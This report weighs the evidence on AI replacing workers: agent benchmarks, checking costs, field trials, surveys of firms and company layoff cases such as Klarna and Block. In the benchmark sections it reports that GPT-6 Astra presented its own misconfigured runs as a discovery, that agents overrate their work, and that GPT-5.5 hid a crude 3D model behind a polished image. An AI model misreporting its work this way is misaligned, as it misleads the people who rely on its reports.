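Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work from freelancers, along with the briefs and files needed to redo it. The 240 projects include 3D models, architectural plans, videos, sound editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

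Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The majority decides. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because they rejected nearly everything. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

At launch the best agent, Manus, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money. It succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, so its successes were mostly on cheaper ones. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results and missing parts in 36%. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

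*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for the company's cheaper Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but it can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

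Some of the improvement came from a better setup. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised the work before submission. A company could provide the same setup, so the comparison is still relevant to employers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at the 15.8% success rate, more than the average fee professionals charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be about $360, well below the average fee but still above the median. Neither estimate includes paying someone to check which projects succeeded.

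The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer. Current models can take minutes to finish some coding or digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game. A manager therefore can't use the length of an assignment to decide whether to give it to an agent.

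### Office tasks and Epoch AI's own work

GDPval's tasks are closer to ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own jobs, and other experts compared the AI's results with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional in almost half of the comparisons, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Around the time of GDPval's launch, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was completing one project in forty.

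Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two tests to the content and context of the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, whereas their own projects include a lot of design, video and 3D work. GDPval is probably more relevant to a forecast about office payroll. But an expert who prefers the AI's memo to a colleague's may still need to correct it before sending it to a client.

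The choice of occupations is also open to dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are uneven. Their test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. This is a sensible way to follow the best models but a poor way to estimate savings across the economy, since, as they point out, many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2.

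Epoch AI ran a much smaller but stricter test. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

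In November Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

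In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word allowance too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Someone who accepted the report because most of it was sound would have published a false result.

The test covers only one research organisation, and the graders are judging work that could replace their colleagues' or their own. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered raises the test's failure rate, so the zero passes in November understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

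### Why a success rate is not a replacement rate

Suppose ten people at an insurer handle 800 claims a week. Each claim takes 30 minutes, for a total of 400 hours, or 40 hours per person. The insurer buys an agent that handles 80% of claims correctly. Nobody knows in advance which claims it will get wrong, so a person has to check every claim and redo the 160 failures from scratch.

| Time to check a claim (invented example) | Checking | Redoing failures | Total work | Labour saved | Full-time jobs' worth |
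|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 27 hours | 80 hours | 107 hours | 73% | 7.3 |
| 10 minutes | 133 hours | 80 hours | 213 hours | 47% | 4.7 |
| 20 minutes | 267 hours | 80 hours | 347 hours | 13% | 1.3 |
| 25 minutes | 333 hours | 80 hours | 413 hours | −3% | −0.3 |

As long as redoing a claim takes the normal time, the calculation reduces to:

**labour saved = success rate − (time to check a case ÷ time to do it by hand)**

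If each check takes ten minutes, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves less than half of the labour. The insurer could then manage with six people instead of ten, provided they worked only on claims. If each check took 24 minutes, the agent would save no labour. With ten-minute checks and a 95% success rate, it would save 62%.

The real saving would probably be lower. The agent is likely to fail on the harder claims, and if those take 45 minutes each to redo, the saving drops from 47% to 37%. Checkers also make mistakes, and if they miss one failure in ten, 16 wrong decisions a week reach customers. If each takes two hours to correct, the saving is about 41% even if the failed claims are no harder than average, before any compensation or lost business.

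Checking matters less when the work is long and mistakes are easy to see. Graders on the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes on average to judge projects whose median length was 11.5 hours. However, they had a professional's finished version to compare with, which a client who hires an agent would not have. Scherer points out that in software, a computer can often check automatically whether the output works. This helps explain why coding is unusually open to automation, and why results from coding may not apply to other office work.

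If the agent could recognise its own failures and pass them to a person, nobody would need to check the rest, and the insurer would save the full 80%. Current models aren't good at this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a client would have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

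Using a second AI to check results has worked only partly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between agents, but not decide which results to send to customers.

### Trials inside companies

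Field studies measure how output changes when a real employer introduces AI, including the effect of checking and correcting the AI's work. The best known is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and workers could use, edit or ignore them.

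Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. If the number of customer problems had stayed the same, the company could have handled them in 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). That saving is useful but far too small to support forecasts of mass replacement. However, the study tested an early assistant, and a person still dealt with every customer, so its result isn't an upper limit on what agents could save.

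Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested an AI system closer to an agent in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Interviews by AI led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and those who started were more likely to still be in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI.

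The AI conducted the interviews by itself, but human recruiters evaluated them and decided whom to hire. With less interviewing to do, recruiters may have time to assess more applicants, or the firm may need fewer recruiters. The experiment measured the quality of hiring, so it doesn't show which happens.

### Robots and driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis are the clearest commercial case of a machine doing a manual task without a person checking each result. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour, those rides would take about 5,000 drivers.

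Waymo told a US senator the same month that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time to advise a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It still needs other workers to clean, charge and repair the vehicles. Even so, the ratio shows how much labour a company can save once a system is reliable enough to need only occasional help.

Robots in warehouses and factories mostly do narrower jobs. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Many of its robots carry shelves or carts to workers, who handle the goods. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. In 2025, robots from the start-up Figure did a single repetitive task at a BMW factory, loading metal parts. The company reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour.

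Laboratory results have since improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks of robot-control software. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of software designed only to control robots. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% in a simulated test with two robot arms.

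Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If progress continued at the rate seen since September, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months of progress is a weak basis for a one-year projection, and $12 would often be too expensive. A worker who earns $20 an hour and needs five minutes for the same task costs about $1.70 in wages.

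### What the tests leave out

Most kinds of work have no good test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in the O\*NET database. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The map covers 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. A forecast for the whole economy therefore extends results from a small and unusual part of it, though the missing tests don't show that AI would fail at the untested work.

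Even for the work they cover, the tests give AI agents much of the information that an employee would have to find. For the Remote Labor Index, a freelancer had already put together a brief and all the necessary files. In an office, an employee may have to discover that the client's spreadsheet is out of date, or that the finance director will reject any plan that moves spending into next year. Employees learn such things over months. Epoch AI's test comes closest to including them because models have to gather context themselves.

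Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as making a website rank higher in search results. They warn that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the excluded work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

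The scores also leave out responsibility for mistakes. An insurer may keep a person on every large claim, even when the agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff, because of the need Garicano describes for someone to blame.

Customers who prefer dealing with people could also slow replacement, but in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Applicants may value a convenient interview time more than a human voice. Patients receiving a diagnosis or families arranging a funeral may feel differently, and a company can't infer their choices from an experiment on job interviews.

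### Rising scores and redesigned work

Lists of what agents can't yet do go out of date quickly. The highest success rate of any agent on freelance projects more than doubled between July and November 2026. Prices are falling too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's and output up to 30% faster.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sudden gains on small groups of tasks from gradual gains across many. Gradual gains would give employers and workers more warning. An insurer, for example, would see its agent's success rate climb for several years before it could stop checking claims. If the gains were sudden, a team could go from needing all its staff to needing very few within one budget year.

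Companies can also change the work to suit the agent. The insurer in the example could have customers submit claims on a structured form, so that software can compare each payment with the policy. If this cut checking from ten minutes to two minutes, the labour saved would rise from 47% to 73% without any improvement in the agent. If the agent's success rate also rose to 95%, the labour saved would reach 88%. Trials that put an agent into an unchanged job don't measure these savings, so they can underestimate how much labour a company will eventually save.

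But redesigned work can also need more human labour. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of work. The finding is about projects that involve AI, so freelancers in other fields may be losing work at the same time. Still, it means some clients who could have used AI to buy fewer hours of human work chose more ambitious projects instead.

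## What firms expected from AI and what they later reported

Managers decide how many people their companies employ, so their expectations about AI deserve attention as forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms about AI and staffing every August since 2024. In both comparisons of firms' expectations with their later reports, far fewer firms reported AI layoffs than had expected them.

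### The New York Fed's August surveys

The bank surveys service firms and manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey, and its economists publish the results on the blog Liberty Street Economics. The service-firm figures below come from the posts *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Firms reported on the previous six months and gave expectations for the next six. The first row shows shares of all service firms, and the other rows show shares of those using AI or planning to.

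| Service firms | Reported 2024 | Expected 2024 | Reported 2025 | Expected 2025 | Reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 25% | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Lay off workers because of AI | 10% | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers because of AI | Not asked | Not asked | 12% | Nearly a quarter | 15% |
| Hire more workers because of AI | 5% | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrain workers because of AI | 24% | 53% | Over a third | Nearly half | Over a third |

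This is only a rough test, because the periods don't match. The 13% of firms that said in August 2025 that they expected layoffs were forecasting the months up to February 2026. The 4% that reported layoffs in August 2026 were describing the months since February. If many firms had laid off workers in the autumn and then stopped, the forecast would have been right, but the August 2026 survey would not have counted those layoffs. To explain the gap in both years, the same pattern would have to have occurred the year before, when 12% expected layoffs and 1% later reported them. The group of firms also changed, since many of the AI users surveyed in 2026 had not been using AI a year earlier.

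The rise from 1% to 4% looks less like a trend when 2024 is included. As a share of all service firms, including those that don't use AI, about 2.5% reported AI layoffs in 2024, 0.4% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. None of these figures measures how many people lost their jobs, because a firm that dismissed one person counts the same as one that dismissed a hundred.

Firms also expected to do more retraining than they later reported, so they may simply overestimate how quickly they will reorganise. But they did not overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. If use rose steadily between the last two surveys, about half of service firms were using it by February 2026, while 44% had expected to be.

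More firms changed their hiring because of AI than laid off workers because of it. In 2026, about 15% of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, and about 13% had hired more. The year before, firms that reduced hiring because of AI had mostly done so for jobs requiring a degree. By contrast, most of the workers that firms reported laying off in 2024 had no more than a high school education. Manufacturers reported no layoffs due to AI in any of the three years, although the share using AI rose from 16% to 51%.

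The effects are small partly because most firms use AI lightly. At the median AI-using service firm in 2026, 17% of workers used AI, compared with 7% at the median manufacturer. Three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest, which could mean using only free tools, and about 5% called it a major strategic investment. The surveys are therefore good evidence that buying chatbots rarely leads to layoffs, but they provide little evidence about firms that give agents whole processes to run.

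Cost was among the reasons firms without AI gave least often for not using it. About half said AI didn't suit their work, and roughly a quarter said it wasn't yet good enough to help them.

### How large a cut executives expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, working with three central banks and an Australian university. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and covered the size of AI's effect as well as its direction.

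The researchers took unusual care over who answered their surveys. In the US and the UK, recruiters phoned people to confirm their position and company before adding them to the panel. The German central bank drew its sample from the official business register. American and British participants are unpaid, which the researchers see as an advantage because paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract impostors. In earlier research they cite, impostors made up as many as 80% of respondents.

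Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years. The average effect on employment was close to zero, with declines of 0.09% in the US and 0.14% in the UK and small gains in Germany and Australia.

For the next three years, 63% of respondents still expected AI to have no effect on staff numbers. Another 18% expected it to reduce their staff by less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger cut. On average, respondents expected a 0.7% fall, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2% and British executives 1.4%. These figures are far smaller than some executives' public predictions, such as Farley's that AI would replace half of white-collar workers.

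The average depends on how the researchers turned ranges into numbers. They counted every change of less than 5% as 2.5% and every larger change as 7.5%. The expected cuts then come to 1.05% of jobs (18% × 2.5% + 8% × 7.5%), and the firms that expected to grow reduce the net cut to 0.7%. But "more than 5%" has no upper limit. If the firms in that group expected to cut a fifth of their staff on average, the overall fall would be about 1.7%, which is still small but more than twice the published figure.

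NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. This figure is based on answers from only some of the British firms that expected a cut, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

In another survey, reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), nearly two-thirds of about 1,250 managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over two years. On average, managers expected AI to reduce hiring of entry-level staff slightly more than hiring of experienced staff. On a scale where 3 meant no effect, the average answer was 2.68 for entry-level staff and about 0.14 higher for experienced staff.

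Executives' forecasts about their own firms deserve some trust. Yotzov and colleagues compared earlier forecasts of sales and employment with the results a year later and found that they matched well. In one comparison, though, firms that had expected ten percentage points more employment growth than others had only about five points more. Predicting next year's staffing in a familiar business is also easier than predicting what a new technology will do in three years.

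Executives are also revising their expectations quickly. British firms expected AI to cut employment over three years by 0.8% when surveyed in early 2025, and by 1.4% in the survey that ended in January 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the same executives might well give a larger figure today.

By contrast, about 3,000 US employees who were asked the same questions predicted, on average, that AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Executives probably know more about hiring plans, while employees may know more about how much of their work AI can do. The forecasts run to the end of 2028, so neither group has been proved right yet.

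Even perfect forecasts from these firms would not show AI's effect on total employment. The survey leaves out companies that don't exist yet. A new insurer that opens with 50 people and many AI agents would add 50 jobs, but it might also take customers from an older insurer that employs 500, whose executives hadn't expected the new competitor. The researchers also didn't ask how employment would change if AI made products cheaper or people richer. And executives answered for their own staff, so if a firm stopped using an outside call centre, the jobs lost there wouldn't appear in its answer.

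### Why other surveys find many more firms expecting cuts

Mercer, a consulting business owned by Marsh, produced a much more alarming number from a survey in September and October 2025. Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026) reports on the share of executives who expect AI to lead to "at least some headcount reduction" within two years. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, put that share at 99%, but it overstated the finding by attributing the view to chief executives and adding that almost every employer was planning to cut jobs. The 825 people in Mercer's sample were senior executives of various kinds, and expecting some reduction is different from planning one.

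In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, 41% of employers expected to downsize by 2030 as AI became able to replicate more roles. Employers could choose several responses to AI, and more of them planned to retrain existing staff to work with it (77%), hire people with the skills to do so (62%) or move employees out of disrupted roles (47%).

When firms are asked whether they made any staff reductions, a very large percentage can say yes even if the reductions were tiny. For example, imagine two hypothetical groups of 100 companies, with 1,000 employees at each company.

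| Invented group | Companies expecting any cut | Jobs cut | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 companies each cut 5 jobs | 99% | 495 | 0.5% |
| 10 companies each cut 300 jobs | 10% | 3,000 | 3% |

The second group would lose six times as many jobs as the first, even though the first would produce the more dramatic headline. Mercer's 99% is therefore compatible with an average cut of less than 1% or one of 20%. The figure is nearly useless as a forecast of savings, and it will be hard to prove wrong because a single lost job is enough to make an executive's answer correct.

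But wording doesn't explain the whole difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about a longer period than Mercer did, yet only 26% of executives in their survey expected any cut at all. Their question was about the effect on a firm's total number of employees, and "no impact" was a possible answer. An executive who expects to lose ten clerks and hire ten engineers could choose that answer and still tell Mercer that AI will lead to some headcount reduction.

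Company size probably matters too. The World Economic Forum surveyed just over 1,000 employers with 14.1 million workers, an average of around 14,000 each. A company that large has so many kinds of job that AI is likely to remove a few. The executives in the four-country study also expected deeper cuts at larger firms. Mercer collected its answers online through an outside company, and may have reached a different mix of executives from those on the central banks' panels.

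The rest of Mercer's results suggest that its executives expected to reorganise their workforces more than shrink them. In Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), 65% of them expected AI to lead them to redeploy or retrain 11–30% of their workforce within two years. More than half named a talent shortage as the main outside influence on their staffing plans.

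The World Economic Forum also asked about pay, which is a more direct test of the claim that companies will save mainly on staff. Only 7% of employers expected wages to take a smaller share of their revenue by 2030, while 52% expected a larger share. The question covered every influence on wages, including competition for staff, so a company could save money through AI and still expect the share to rise. But if most employers had expected AI to shrink their payrolls dramatically, more than 7% should have expected the share to fall.

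A third way to present such answers is as a net balance, the percentage of firms adding staff because of AI minus the percentage cutting staff because of it. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), of the data company S&P Global, reported a worldwide balance of −5 points for the past year and −2 points for the next. These firms expected job losses to ease, unlike the New York firms, which expected more layoffs than they had just reported. Large companies expected a balance of −13 points for the next year, while small companies expected +3.

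A net balance counts firms rather than jobs, so the worldwide figure could understate the effect on employment if large companies make most of the cuts. It also relies on managers to identify what caused the changes in staffing. De Lima and colleagues note that 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. In their survey, the share of large enterprises reporting AI-related job losses exceeded the share reporting gains by only 8 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that AI cannot be the only reason for the falls. In a separate S&P Global survey, 24% of organisations named reducing headcount as an aim of their AI projects, while 64% named making processes more efficient.

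### What changed when employers learned that jobs were automatable

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested whether firms expect few job losses because they underestimate AI, which surveys can't show. They ran an experiment on German tax firms, inviting every registered tax adviser in the country to take part between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed 1,736 responses.

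Participants first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations machines could already do. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw only their own estimates again, while the other three also saw expert estimates for two or all four occupations. The experts, from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, considered 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks automatable, 80% of a certified tax assistant's, 62% of a tax adviser's and 57% of an auditor's. Nearly all participants had underestimated the share for tax clerks.

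The information changed people's beliefs but had no detectable effect on their plans to hire or dismiss staff over the next three years. The table gives the estimated effects at the average change in belief among those who saw all four expert figures.

| Outcome | Effect of the information |
|---|---|
| Believed share of clerks' work that machines could do | +13.1 percentage points |
| Planned hiring and dismissals | No detectable change |
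| Expected revenue growth | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | +2.6 points |
| Expected cost growth | No detectable change |
| Expected wage growth | +0.3 points |
| Firms planning further training | About +5 points |
| Firms planning to adopt AI | +9.4 points |

Brüll and colleagues also matched the responses to online job advertisements from April to August 2025 to see what firms did afterwards. The information had no clear effect on whether a firm advertised a vacancy. About 1.3% of firms would normally have done so, and the results make a fall of more than 0.19 percentage points, about a seventh of that rate, unlikely. The experiment could have missed a smaller decline.

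These employers expected to make more money from AI mainly by having each employee serve more clients. A government fee schedule fixes the price of many tax services, so a firm that works faster doesn't have to charge clients less. Tax clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023, so a firm that dismissed one could have had trouble finding a replacement if the software didn't work well enough. Some employers wrote that clients wanted personal explanations and that a few still brought in paper receipts.

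Firms with falling demand, plenty of applicants or more employees might react differently. The median firm in the experiment had nine employees, too few for the hours saved to add up easily to a whole job. The firms also received information only about what machines could do in principle, and an employer that has watched an agent complete a month's bookkeeping has a stronger reason to change its plans.

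Among firms that already used AI regularly, the information somewhat reduced both planned dismissals and planned hiring. These firms may expect their current staff to handle more work, in which case payroll would not grow and no one would be dismissed.

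## Companies that said AI replaced staff, and counts of such layoffs

Unlike surveys of firms, public announcements sometimes name the companies that cut jobs or the AI systems that took over the work. Five of the best-known cases differ in how much work the AI took over and in which company's payroll shrank.

| Company | Jobs | Work the AI took over | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2024 | 700 agents' worth of work, later 853 | Routine customer questions | The agents worked for outside contractors |
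| Salesforce, 2025 | About 4,000 | Customer support | Some staff moved to other jobs in the company |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025 | 45 | Phone calls | The bank reversed the cuts within weeks |
| Block, 2026 | More than 4,000 | Not specified | Staff numbers had tripled in three years |
| Amazon, 2025–26 | 30,000 corporate posts | Not specified | The chief executive said AI did not cause the first round |

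### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The assistant handled two-thirds of customer service requests, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Many were simple questions, such as whether a payment had arrived. Klarna also said the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to two.

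The 700 agents worked for outside customer service companies, not for Klarna. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, later said that Klarna had bought less work from these companies and that their staff had moved on to other clients. The trade publication CX Dive quotes him as saying that "nobody lost their job". He is a more reliable source on Klarna's own staff than on what the contractors did with theirs. In Klarna's accounts, the saving appears as lower spending on suppliers.

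Klarna's own workforce also shrank, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the fall in 2023 was not directly due to AI. The company then stopped hiring anyone except engineers, so its headcount fell as people left. By August 2024 it had 3,800 employees, down from a peak of 5,000. Fortune (2024) suggested that Klarna might be overstating AI's part in its improved results, since falling interest rates had also helped and many technology companies were cutting staff after hiring too many.

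In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting people again, in what CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* calls an "Uber type of setup". EMARKETER reported that the recruits would replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna still used through contractors.

Klarna kept using the assistant, although many people cite this case as proof that replacing staff with AI failed. CXM (2025) reported from Klarna's earnings call that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Klarna is therefore the best-documented case here of a replacement that lasted, although it covers only part of the customer service operation. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 people, the assistant was doing about 22% of the total labour (853 ÷ 3,853). It could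 still handle two-thirds of the requests, because the easy ones take the least time.

Klarna's results show that a large fall in headcount can save little. Klarna (2026) reported that headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 and revenue had grown by 104%, but operating expenses had fallen by only 8%. Higher pay explains part of the difference. Klarna told investors in November 2025 that its headcount had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, while the average cost of an employee had risen from $126,000 to $203,000.

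| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,527 | 2,907 | −47% |
| Average cost per employee | $126,000 | $203,000 | +61% |
| Implied payroll | $696 million | $590 million | −15% |

Nearly half of Klarna's staff had gone, but its payroll was only about 15% lower. The real saving may have been larger, because a company with twice the revenue would normally have hired more people, but nobody can observe how many people Klarna would have hired without AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue rose by 12% and its net loss narrowed, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026).

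### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in September 2025 that he had cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Salesforce's AI agents were handling about half of the conversations with customers.

The company then said that the agents had reduced the number of cases reaching its support engineers, that it no longer needed to fill every support vacancy, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other teams. Those employees stayed on the payroll, so the saving was smaller than the pay of 4,000 people.

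Salesforce's annual filings don't report support staff separately. They showed its total workforce growing 5%, from 72,682 in January 2024 to 76,453 in January 2025, and gave no sign that the company was about to cut its support staff by more than two-fifths. Benioff had also announced plans to hire up to 2,000 people to sell AI products.

Benioff was also advertising, since Salesforce sells the same kind of agents to other companies and its own support department is the product's most prominent customer. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate the number of jobs replaced. But Salesforce also has an unusually good chance of making the system work, because the people who built it can fix it.

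### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and said the jobs had not been redundant. It let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving.

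The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was reason to doubt that it had saved the work of 45 people. In a 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each avoided call would have had to take about 51 minutes. If calls took ten minutes each, the bank would have saved about nine people's work.

The reversal is better evidence about this bank's planning than about voice systems in general. The bank employs around 50,000 people, so the cuts affected fewer than one in a thousand, and the sums involved would have been too small to notice in its accounts. The public knows about the mistake mainly because a union had the members, the information and the legal standing to challenge it.

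### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made the largest cut relative to its size. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would go from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do more, and that the business was growing and not in trouble. The share price then rose by more than 20%. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) lists Block with Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that attributed large layoffs to AI that year.

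Dorsey did not list tasks that AI had taken over from the 4,000 people. Block had developed an AI agent called Goose, which its engineers used to write software, but the cuts went well beyond engineering. Less than a year earlier, when Block laid off more than 900 people, Dorsey had told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI.

Over-hiring is at least as plausible an explanation. Block's annual filings record 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and 12,428 at the end of 2022. Even after the cuts, the company had over 50% more employees than before the pandemic, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people. AI may still have affected how many jobs he was willing to cut. If Block keeps growing for several years with about 6,000 employees, that would show it didn't need the other 4,000, but not whether AI had made them unnecessary or they had been unnecessary already.

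Block expected to spend $450–500 million on the restructuring, or roughly $110,000–125,000 for each person who left.

### Amazon's offices and warehouses

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The cuts totaled about 9% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink that workforce, so many people assumed his prediction was coming true.

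After the first round, Jassy told investors that the cuts were a response to a culture with too many layers of management, and that neither money nor AI had driven them, at least for the time being. Amazon never described an AI system that had taken over the work of these 30,000 people.

Some observers suspected that Amazon was cutting staff to pay for data centres. The company recorded $1.8 billion in severance costs in the third quarter of 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Assuming each lost post had cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, enough to cover less than 4% of that spending.

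Amazon's warehouses are a better example of machines reducing the need for workers, though not through layoffs. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picked, packed and delivered. By 2033 the company could avoid hiring more than 600,000 people while selling twice as many products. Its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, already needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without robots.

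Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and cited its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Both statements could be true, since seasonal hiring is weak evidence about permanent staffing. The outcome of the 2027 target is not yet known, and outsiders will find it difficult to judge because the target compares Amazon's future workforce with the one it would have had without the robots.

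### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs. It records the job cuts that US-based employers announce and the reason each employer gives. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says the count draws on the mass layoff notices that companies file with state labour departments.

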